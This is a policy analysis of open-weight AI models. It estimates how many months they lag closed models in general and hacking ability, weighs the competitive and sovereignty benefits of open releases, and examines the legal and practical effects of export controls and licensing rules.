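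Most general estimates of the gap rely heavily on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read. Developers can train on similar questions, or on the questions themselves, and Epoch AI suspects that open developers do this more aggressively than closed developers do. Across nine public benchmarks in 2026, open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind closed ones, compared with 8 to 10 months across eight private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders mostly cannot see.

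CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar contrast. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 per cent. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, they scored 42 and 78 per cent. GPT-5.5's odds of success were therefore about 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and about 5 times on the private one. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

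Training for benchmarks probably explains only part of the difference. PortBench also involves longer tasks than most public tests, and open models may be weaker at those. Some private benchmarks may also overstate the gap. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, which could have helped a closed model reach some scores early. Still, a hospital or company choosing a model for its own work should expect a gap nearer to the private figure, since its tasks are not on any public test.

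CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. This result falls between the two ranges. In September 2026, Epoch AI measured a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test in which models answer questions about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

### AISI's tests of hacking

Governments have measured models' hacking ability separately from their general ability. The most detailed public study is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. It used two kinds of test on two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

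The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. Eighteen were suitable for someone with technical training but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

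The second test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

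AISI combined these results into an estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months. Its unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025 had put the lag at 6 to 10 months. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. The networks also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a high score does not show that a model could break into a well-run company.

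The open-weight models were much cheaper to use. AISI calculated the following costs from the developers' advertised prices.

| Models compared | One run of 100 million tokens | One task that both always solve |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

AISI ran the open models on other companies' computers, so its own costs may have differed. The price difference still matters for misuse, because an attacker could make 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the cost of one with Opus 4.5. Measuring the lag at the same number of tokens leaves out this advantage.

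### The joint test of Kimi K3

Later that month, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot had published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results on "The Last Ones" and on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software and scores how far a model gets with each. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench percentages.

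| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that gave the model full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps completed in the simulated network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model at hacking that the institutes had tested, but it was well behind the leading models. It was much closer in general ability, and Raschka estimates that it was 95 days behind when its weights were released. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it on the outputs of Claude models, which would have taught it little about advanced hacking because they decline such requests.

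The institutes did not convert these results into months. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability has a wide margin of error because it relies on ExploitBench alone, while the estimates for other models draw on several tests. The averages also don't show that Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the most reliable closed models. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries seven times has a 52 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Against a real company, the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

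### Reconciling the estimates

Later tests covered stronger open models, including GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in mid-August. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 matched the scores that the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's separate hacking index. CAISI had estimated that the same model was about four months behind. The estimates may differ partly because they count from different dates. Mantell and Stewart describe Epoch AI's figure as comparing "today's best open-weight model" with closed models from 6 to 7 months before, which suggests that Epoch AI counted back from October. If so, GLM-5.3 was 4 to 5 months behind when it was released.

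AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) has the newest hacking result. AISI built three new simulated networks with stronger security, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well on them as Claude Mythos 5, from June. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, a lag of about five months. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

| Source and date | What it measured | Lag in months |
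|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 without near ties |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 at release | 6 in general, 4 in hacking |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, two open models at release | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 at release, 3 a month later |
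| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out | 5 |

A lag of four to seven months at release fits most of the 2026 results. Raschka's shorter figure is for an unusually strong open model soon after its release, measured on an index of general ability. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model on the same index, was 175 days (almost six months) behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

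It is less clear whether open models lag further in hacking than in general. Epoch AI's two indices suggest they do, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. For a rule about hacking, an assessor should use an estimate of the lag in hacking rather than adjust a general estimate by a fixed number of months. None of these studies estimates the lag for biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its results to other skills.

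It is also unclear whether the gap is narrowing or widening. AISI's estimate fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, and AISI says the gap has broadly held since then. Cloutier and colleagues also see a narrowing. But Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly, and in the comparison of public and private benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, and has grown since. A rule should not depend on the gap closing or widening at a predictable rate.

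### Other sources of error

Testers may fail to draw out everything a model can do, a problem called weak elicitation. It often affects open models more, because testers know less about how to get the best from them. CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

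How an open model is hosted can also affect its score. Many testers use outside hosting companies to keep private questions away from the developer, but a faulty set-up can make the model perform worse without testers noticing. To avoid this, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checked that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. Even so, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 an ExploitBench score of 21.4 per cent in one report and 24.4 per cent in the Kimi K3 report two weeks later.

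Token limits can hide a model's ability, since it may need more tokens than the test allows. AISI checked this on its short tasks by raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and using a larger set of 96 tasks. The open models still matched the same closed models. The limit matters more in the simulated network, where a cheap model could keep going or start again many times for the price of a single run with an expensive model.

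The measurements also rest on few releases. One new model can suddenly change the result, as Kimi K2.6 did in April, and an average over five months may depend on three or four open models. Missing test results make this worse. In October 2025, Epoch AI did not yet have enough results to score gpt-oss-120b, and warned that the gap probably looked larger than it was. Its May 2026 data had no score for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out four days after Kimi K2.6.

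An open-weight model often has two release dates. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Counting from the hosted launch would shorten Raschka's lag by about eleven days. The launch date suits a study of competition, because customers can already use the model, while the date of the weights' release suits a study of misuse, because the developer keeps control of the model until then.

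### Models that developers withhold

Counting closed models that the public cannot use makes the lag longer. Developers often test a finished model for months before releasing it, and they never sell some models. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, so it acknowledges that its estimates of the lag may be too low.

Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training. They calculate that Anthropic waited 114 days before releasing Fable 5, if it finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026. Adding those 114 days to Kimi K3's 95-day lag would give a lag of almost seven months. The right number of days to add is probably smaller, since Moonshot must also have spent some time between training Kimi K3 and releasing it.

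Restricted models such as Claude Mythos Preview are harder to classify because some outsiders can use them. In CAISI's July tests, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-5.5, the best model on general sale in that comparison, and 21 per cent for GLM-5.2. Including Mythos Preview therefore widens the gap between GLM-5.2 and the leading model in the comparison from 19 points to 36.

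A developer can also improve a restricted model without announcing a new one, which can make a measurement of the frontier out of date. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before.

The institutes tested closed models with their outer safeguards switched off to measure the models' full capabilities. Ordinary customers get the same models with the safeguards on. For a criminal who can't get past the safeguards, an open model five months behind in ability may already be the best hacking tool available.

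The right starting date for the preparation window depends on when the organisation that has to prepare got access to a comparable closed model. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's own ExploitBench test. Organisations that received Mythos Preview in April had more than four months with it before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. A hospital outside that group had to wait until June, when Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on sale, so it had less than three months to prepare.

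## Measuring what open releases contribute to competition, research and independence

A short lag between closed and open models also benefits ordinary users, who soon get an open model close to the best closed ones. A rule that delays or blocks releases reduces that benefit. Only benefits that users could not get from another model count in a release's favour, just as only marginal risk counts against it. If a clinic's note-taking software works equally well on last year's open model, the clinic loses nothing when a rule blocks this year's.

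| Benefit a rule could reduce | Usable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lower prices and easier switching | Price of a fixed level of ability, and the weeks customers take to move to a better model | Closed rivals and cheaper chips lower prices too |
| A larger choice of suppliers | Open models' share of tokens served and, separately, of revenue | Misses models that people run on their own machines |
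| New firms and derivative models | Firms with paying customers, and derivatives in regular use, that depend on a covered model | Raw counts include thousands of abandoned copies |
| Research that needs the weights | Studies that had to inspect or alter a model, and the weakest model that would have been enough | The value may take years to appear |
| Privacy from local use | Confidential work done in-house, and the cost of a private hosted alternative | Nobody observes most local use |
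| National independence | Share of important services that would survive a supplier's withdrawal, and the ability they would lose | Requires a guess about who might withdraw |

These measures overlap, so an assessor should not simply add them up. A start-up that saves money by using an open model would count under both prices and new firms.

### How open models lower the price of closed ones

A company can benefit from open models without using one. Closed developers usually post one price for all API customers. If that price is too high, the customers who find it easiest to switch will leave for an open model. The developer can't identify these customers in advance and offer a discount to them alone, so to keep them it has to charge everyone less. Large companies with negotiated contracts gain only if their supplier believes they might leave.

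Competition between hosts keeps open models cheap. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) examined 43 open-weight models available from their developers and at least two other companies. The developer usually charged more than the cheapest outside host, with a median ratio of about 3.7. DeepSeek charged only about a tenth more, while Alibaba charged nearly six times as much.

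These hosts also protect customers from later price rises. At the end of August 2026, DeepSeek nearly quadrupled its price for V4 Flash. A year earlier, Google had more than tripled its price for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model. DeepSeek's customers could look for another host of the same model, but Google's had to pay the higher price or change models.

The study includes a formula for the price a developer should set when it launches a model:

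(price − cost) / price = 1 / (λ × (1 − S))

Here λ measures how strongly customers react to price, and S is the developer's share of the market. Suppose λ is 1.87 and open models reduce a closed developer's share from 27 to 20 per cent. Its best profit margin then falls from 73 to 67 per cent, which lowers its price by about 19 per cent for every customer. This only illustrates the mechanism, because Zhang and colleagues could not observe closed developers' margins and derived the 1.87 figure from the same formula, using margins on open-weight models.

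Actual prices have reacted less directly. In January 2025, DeepSeek charged roughly a tenth of its competitors' prices for V3 and R1. Over the following eight weeks, Zhang and colleagues counted only 17 price cuts among 246 paid models, and five of those were DeepSeek's own. The models priced furthest above V3 became 9 per cent cheaper on average.

Customers gained much more by moving to newer models. The study used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models from nearly every major company. Between early 2024 and October 2026, prices for a given level of ability, speed and other features fell by 71 per cent a year, while models already on sale became only 14 per cent cheaper a year. Nobody knows how much of the 71 per cent is due to open models, since new closed models and cheaper computing also contributed. An assessor who attributed all of it to open releases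 would greatly overstate the benefit that a rule could remove.

### An economic model of the narrowing gap

Zhang and colleagues also estimated what happens when open models catch up. They assume that each customer chooses an AI model based on its ability, its price and random personal preference. A model one standard deviation stronger than another, on a scale built from benchmark results, attracts about 15 times as much use if the two are otherwise alike.

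The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Customers can always choose an open-weight alternative sold at cost, which improves at the same rate as the frontier unless the gap changes.
- When that alternative improves, it draws customers from all other models in proportion to their existing shares.
- Closed developers do not change their prices in response, so the estimated gain excludes the price effect described above.
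- Only companies' profits and customers' gains count, so misuse does not enter the result.

Between early 2024 and May 2026, the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. The frontier advanced by about 1.03 standard deviations a year, so the gap shrank from roughly nine months to four and a half. The four-and-a-half-month lag is close to most of the 2026 estimates for general ability.

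The model turns this narrowing into a gain for customers in three steps. Ability has a coefficient of 2.74 per standard deviation, so closing the gap by 0.36 makes the open alternative e^(2.74 × 0.36), or about 2.7, times as attractive. If it started with 19 per cent of the market, its new share is

0.19 × 2.7 / (0.81 + 0.19 × 2.7) = 0.39

The average customer's gain is the logarithm of the denominator, about 0.28. Dividing this by λ converts it into money. Zhang and colleagues estimated λ at 0.69 by comparing models with different prices, which puts the gain at 49 per cent of customers' annual spending on paid models. If λ is 1.87, they put the gain at 18 per cent. They could not determine which value of λ is right.

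| Result in the model | Before the gap narrows | After |
|---|---|---|
| Market share of the open alternative | 19% | 39% |
| Share a closed developer would lose to it in a year if all closed developers stopped improving | 41% | 66% |
| Profit taken from rivals, relative to customer gains the developer can't charge for | 0.74 | 0.51 |

The last row concerns closed developers' incentive to invest. When a developer improves its model, part of its reward is profit taken from competitors, which makes society no richer. Customers also gain some value that the developer cannot charge for. If the profit taken from competitors is smaller than this uncharged value, the developer invests less than would be best for companies and customers together. That profit was already the smaller of the two, and stronger open models reduce it further relative to the uncharged value. In this economic model, open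 releases therefore help customers today but widen the shortfall in investment at the frontier. A government worried about dangerous capabilities may not see slower progress there as a drawback.

The effect on investment could also be weaker than the ratio suggests. Zhang and colleagues hold competitors' strategies fixed, but a closed developer might respond to a strong open model by releasing its next model sooner. A new frontier model loses half its revenue share within about twelve weeks, mostly to newer models from competitors, so leading developers already have to release new models continually to keep their positions.

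The estimated gain to customers is much less certain than the narrowing itself. The 19 per cent is the market share of free services, small models and others without benchmark data, not of open-weight models as a group. Well-known open models such as DeepSeek V3 are counted among the paid competitors. That share also fell from 27 per cent before May 2025 to 15 per cent afterwards, although open models were catching up over the period as a whole. The calculation also applies the past narrowing to the 2026 market, when the narrowing had already happened, so it is closer to a forecast of the gain from another narrowing of the same size.

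The formula can still roughly estimate the cost of a delay. In 30 days the frontier advances by about 0.09 standard deviations. If a rule set the whole open alternative back by that much, customers would lose the equivalent of 3 to 7 per cent of their spending, depending on λ. Most rules would cover only a few of the models in that 19 per cent, which would reduce the loss. OpenRouter's customers also switch unusually quickly. They make half of their eventual move to a better model in five or six weeks, while a large company with a tested system may take much longer.

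### Use, derivative models and research

Open models look more important when measured by downloads and derivatives than when measured by use. Hugging Face's count of Qwen derivatives, for example, does not show how many are used, and the company benefits from a busy platform. Zhang and colleagues could not match some of the models on OpenRouter to benchmark data, mostly small models and versions fine-tuned by volunteers. These unmatched models handled 27 per cent of tokens in the first half of 2024, but only 3 per cent in the second half of 2025 and about 10 per cent in the first half of 2026. Most derivatives therefore seem to get little use through hosting companies, although people may run some at home, which marketplace data do not include.

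Open models' share of revenue is also smaller than their share of tokens, because they are cheaper to use. If an open model costs a tenth as much per token as a closed one and serves the same number of tokens, it earns about 9 per cent of their combined revenue. Most of that may go to hosts rather than to the company that trained the model. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) advise governments to base policy on detailed knowledge of how organisations deploy Chinese open models. A survey of hospitals, banks and software companies would provide that knowledge better than download counts.

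*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty are building language models, and 40 of those disclose their method. Nineteen started from an existing open-weight model, 17 trained one from scratch, and four did both, so 23 of the 40 relied at least partly on somebody else's open release.

There is no comparable figure for research. Özcan and colleagues credit open models with enabling breakthroughs, but an assessor needs to know which studies a rule would have prevented. Hossain and colleagues needed the weights of 21 models for their tampering tests because they had to retrain the models. Many of those tests would have worked on older models, which a new rule would not affect. O'Brien and colleagues trained their own models to study data filtering, so they needed training data and computers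 more than other people's weights. But testing whether a new frontier-level model's safeguards survive tampering requires that model's weights. A rule could preserve some of this work by giving approved laboratories access, but it would exclude researchers overlooked in the approval process.

### Frontier-level and smaller models

Most proposed rules would cover only the most capable open models, so the loss from restricting them depends on how much better they are than the open models the rules don't cover. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's ability affects its use most in programming, which accounts for half of OpenRouter's classified use, and least in trivia. An open model that trailed the best closed one by the current gap of 0.39 standard deviations in ability, but otherwise resembled it, would get about 31 per cent as much use in programming and 81 per cent as much in trivia.

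Customers also keep using older models longer for some tasks than for others. In 2026, models more than a year old handled 12 per cent of translation on OpenRouter but only 0.2 per cent of programming. Blocking a new frontier-level release would therefore hurt software developers far more than translators. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day of its launch, Kimi K3 took first place from Claude Fable 5 on a popular leaderboard for website programming. No smaller open model would have given programmers the same alternative.

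Privacy depends much more on small models, some of which run on a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. A bank or a large hospital group might buy the hardware to run a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but most smaller organisations would have to use a hosting company. For them, the privacy advantage over a closed model is mainly a wider choice of companies to trust with their data.

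People typically download smaller models. A rule with a high threshold would exempt nearly all of these, preserving much of the benefit to hobbyists, teachers and users with confidential data. It would have a larger effect on price competition in demanding work, on new companies that need near-frontier ability, and on national projects that want a strong starting point. It could also hold back future small models, because developers often make them by distilling large ones.

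### Whether open models reduce concentration

The market for paid access to AI models has stayed concentrated, although supporters of open weights, including the signatories of July's industry letter, argue that open models keep a few companies from controlling AI. On OpenRouter, only three developers kept more than 5 per cent of paid revenue throughout the year to May 2026. The sum of squared market shares, a standard measure of concentration, was 0.35, about the same as in a market split equally among three companies. Anthropic earned the most in 106 of the 116 weeks studied.

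Sales to large companies may be even more concentrated. Hrant Kostanyan writes in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026) that three providers account for roughly 88 per cent of US enterprises' AI use through APIs. Kostanyan works for Reflection, which develops open models, and he presents the figure as a reason to invest in them. It is also evidence that the open models already available have not ended this concentration, though the market might have been more concentrated without them. Market shares also do not show any price cuts that closed developers made to keep their customers.

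Open weights have done more for competition among companies that host and adapt models. OpenRouter listed 41 hosting providers in December 2024 and 74 in July 2026. In each half-year up to mid-2026, more than half of the models that Zhang and colleagues tracked had at least two hosts. Hosts compete to serve the same model, and a start-up can build on that model without training its own.

Only a few companies still train leading models. Zhang and colleagues cite costs of $100 million to $1 billion for a single frontier training run. Reflection raised $2 billion in 2025, according to State of AI, before it released Beam. Publishing the weights lets thousands of companies use a model without giving them the means to train a comparable one. If three or four developers stopped publishing, the hosts and start-ups would remain but have few new frontier-level models to work with.

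### Dependence on Chinese models

Most of those developers are Chinese, so an open model can make a user less dependent on American companies and more dependent on Chinese ones. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns Europe that adopting Chinese models uncritically would only replace one dependency with another. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* says that concern about control over AI has spread from a few countries to many.

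In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, showing customers that a government could take away a closed model they relied on. This strengthened the case for open weights, because a customer with a downloaded model would have kept it throughout the dispute. The department later reversed the order, but an analysis on the legal affairs site Lawfare argues that the loss of trust outlasted it. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its own model as free of export-control risk. Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers abroad to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

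Another Lawfare article compares Chinese open models to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies sold abroad two decades ago. Ethiopia depended on such a network, and needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain bargaining power. The comparison fits the chips, cloud services and software around a model better than it fits the weights, because a downloaded model needs no spare parts and its developer cannot switch it off. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, note that open models give Chinese chipmakers something to optimise their products for. If Chinese chips became the cheapest way to run those models, users could become dependent on the hardware.

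The supply of new open models could also end. *A Closing Door on Open Weights*, published by the Washington think tank CNAS in October 2026, considers what China's draft export controls mean for countries that want their own AI. It describes the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights, and reports that in July officials had discussed options as drastic as barring public releases. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which basic models stay open, frontier models undergo a security review and the most sensitive stay in China. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that China is not cutting off the supply now but is showing that it can. She thinks a cut-off would hurt start-ups and research institutions abroad even more than the Chinese AI industry.

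If China stopped releasing its best weights but kept selling access through APIs, which the draft leaves unrestricted, foreign customers would still have a cheap alternative to American models. But they could no longer keep their data in-house, adapt the model freely or go on using it after a political dispute. An assessor who measured only prices would miss most of that loss.

Models that people had already downloaded would continue to work, but they would fall behind by about one standard deviation of ability a year. Users who wanted something newer would turn to the best open model from another country, which in early December 2026 was probably Amazon's Ergo. On Raschka's index, Ergo was about twelve weeks further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so losing Chinese models would have set these users back by about that much. In October, before Amazon released Ergo, they would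 have had to use weaker American models such as Beam. The setback may therefore be longer than twelve weeks if American companies stop publishing models of Ergo's quality, or if they need Chinese models to train their own; Nvidia has already used Chinese models in this way.

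## Predicting how developers, users and attackers would respond

A rule can reduce misuse, or deprive lawful users of a model, only if somebody obeys it. A government can fine a developer with offices in its country, but it can't make someone abroad delete a downloaded copy of a model. Attackers have the least reason to obey, so an assessor has to work out who would obey each version of a rule and what everyone else would do instead.

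### Points of control

Governments have the most power over developers on their own territory. A US licensing rule would almost certainly have stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo without permission, but it would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, four weeks earlier. An article on the law and policy site Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow Chinese progress and would shift the spread of open AI towards Chinese models.

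A government's power over foreign developers depends on what they have to lose. The EU can fine a Chinese company or order its models off the market, but a company that only gives its models away has little European revenue to protect. The US can cut a company off from American suppliers, which may weaken its next model but doesn't affect the weights it has already published.

Ordering hosting sites such as Hugging Face to remove a model mainly stops casual users from getting it. It also disrupts software that downloads the model automatically. Determined users could still get even the largest files elsewhere. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, would take about two and a half days to download at 100 megabits per second.

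Companies that rent out computers are a more promising point of control, because few attackers own the hardware for the largest models. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects, April 2026), Nathan Lambert guessed that running a model with eight trillion parameters would take about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost around $10,000 a day. By the same ratio, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 35 chips, at $3,500 a day. Lambert concludes that far fewer people could run such a model than could download it.

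An attacker can pay a hosting company for each request instead of renting a whole cluster, as Epoch AI's team did for its Firefox attacks. The cost of renting a cluster therefore protects against misuse only if hosting companies also screen their customers, which a rule could require of companies in its jurisdiction. This protection is also temporary. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

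Business users are easy to control. Banks and hospitals have lawyers, auditors and contracts to lose, so most would stop using a banned model within months. Copies that people have already downloaded are the hardest to control. A law could forbid possession, but police would usually find a copy only while investigating somebody for another reason. The government can still make those copies less dangerous by getting flaws repaired in the software that attackers might target.

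### Export controls on published weights

American officials threatened Moonshot with export controls in July 2026, but they are poorly suited to files that anyone can download. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) explains the main obstacles. The Export Administration Regulations, which determine when a company needs a licence to send technology abroad, generally do not cover software that its maker has published free of charge. The Entity List restricts what American companies may supply to a listed firm, so adding Moonshot to it would not prevent an American from downloading Kimi K3.

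The president could instead invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law often used for sanctions. It exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. A court could read the exemption more narrowly for model weights. Stout, who opposes controls on open models, expects restrictions on services and transactions to have the best chance in court. Examples include bans on government purchases and orders like those against Kaspersky, the Russian security company.

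Export controls could also apply before publication, while the developer still has the only copy. But a developer that offers the file to everyone can't comply with limits on who may receive it. Another Just Security article points out that developers would have to check their users' identities, which would destroy open access, and that the controls would do little about domestic misuse. An export licence for publishing weights would in practice be a licence to publish, which raises a constitutional question.

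### The open First Amendment question

A requirement to get official permission before publishing is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. In the best-known software precedent, the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, share an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. A federal district court held that both his academic paper and the program's source code were speech, according to an article on Lawfare.

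People can't read a model's weights the way they can read source code, which is written for people as well as machines. One Lawfare article argues against a general right to distribute weights. Another, which describes a language model as trained on a body of speech, argues that rules on such models should face strict scrutiny, a test that a law survives only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

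In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) classify restrictions on open release as an administrative prior restraint, even though they think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They are setting out a legal framework for constraining dangerous AI, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

An assessor should allow for the chance that a court suspends the rule. If that chance is 40 per cent, a licensing rule that would otherwise avert $10 million of harm a year has an expected benefit of $6 million a year. Duties on hosting companies probably carry less legal risk, because the developer can still publish.

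### How developers would adapt

Developers can obey a rule in ways its drafters did not intend. Their most likely response depends on what triggers the rule and how costly or uncertain compliance is.

| Response | When it is most likely | Effect on misuse | Effect on the open ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a smaller model | The rule applies above a set size or amount of compute | Small if the new model is nearly as capable | Small for the same reason |
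| Delay the weights | The rule sets a waiting period or a slow test | Moderate if defenders use the time | Users wait, and rivals may overtake the model |
| Sell access only | Approval is uncertain or liability is high | Large if no similar open model exists | Users lose the model entirely |
| Move abroad | The rule depends on where the developer is based | Little or none | Foreign users lose little, but the home country loses jobs and oversight |

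Besides the limit of two trillion parameters, China's draft export catalogue has triggers for training compute above 10^26 FLOP and a capability in the global top ten, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). A developer can plan around a limit on size or compute but not one based on rank, because rank depends on what competitors release. Kimi K3.1 Pro came thirteenth on Agent Arena, so it would not meet the top-ten trigger on that ranking, but its size would still bring it under the draft.

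Of the possible responses, a regulator could most easily overlook a developer's decision to sell access to a model without releasing its weights. A developer that expects an expensive test and an unpredictable verdict may never apply for permission to publish. There would then be no refusal on record, even though the rule had kept a model out of the open ecosystem. An assessor can look for this by asking developers about their plans before a rule takes effect and comparing those plans with what they publish.

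Large companies would find it harder than start-ups to move abroad completely, because their staff, chips and customers tie them to one place. A developer could more easily release a model through a foreign partner than relocate. According to an article on Tech Policy Press, sweeping export controls encourage companies to look for lenient jurisdictions, give them less reason to comply and leave governments knowing less about where models go.

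### Lawful users pay more than attackers

A ban on business use affects the people most likely to obey it. Suppose 5,000 American companies use a Chinese open model, switching to another model costs each company $50,000, and the replacement costs $80,000 a year more to run. If 95 per cent obey, the ban costs them about $618 million in the first year.

Suppose also that attackers with the same model add $100 million of harm a year. The ban might stop 2 per cent of that, or $2 million, because a few attackers relied on an American host that dropped the model. The ban would justify its cost on these grounds alone only if attackers were adding about $31 billion of harm a year. The figures are invented, but the imbalance comes mainly from the two compliance rates, 95 and 2 per cent, and no plausible survey would find those rates reversed.

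Substitution can also reduce the burden on lawful users. A company that can move to Ergo keeps its data in-house and may pay little more than before. A company that needs the strongest programming model may have to buy access to a closed model. A ban may also have aims that the example leaves out, such as avoiding hidden flaws in foreign models or dependence on Chinese suppliers.

Attackers can respond to restrictions on open models by keeping copies, using a host in another country or getting illicit access to a closed model. Stout cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy paying customer could also reach. The laboratories wanted training data, but criminals could use the same kind of false accounts.

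A restriction on new releases helps only until a comparable model appears elsewhere. If an American open model were four months ahead of every foreign one, blocking it could delay attackers by up to four months. A coordinated rule that also covered Chinese releases could delay them much longer.

### The June 2026 directive

The closest thing to a real test of substitution involved closed models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, which Khawam notes included foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide until 1 July.

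According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, the government's order was the first export-control measure aimed at particular AI models instead of chips. Anthropic objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the capability that worried the government. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter calling for the order to be reversed, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders.

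There is little evidence that users moved to open models. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June, citing the order as proof that customers could not rely on American models, and its shares rose 33 per cent. But a share price reflects what investors expect and does not show how many users switched. Z.ai had presumably prepared the launch before the order, and a strong new model would have attracted users even without it.

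Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so few companies could have rebuilt their work around it. Most could go back to what they had used the week before, including older Claude models that the order did not cover. The outage lasted 19 days, and OpenRouter's customers take about twice that long to make half of their eventual move to a better model.

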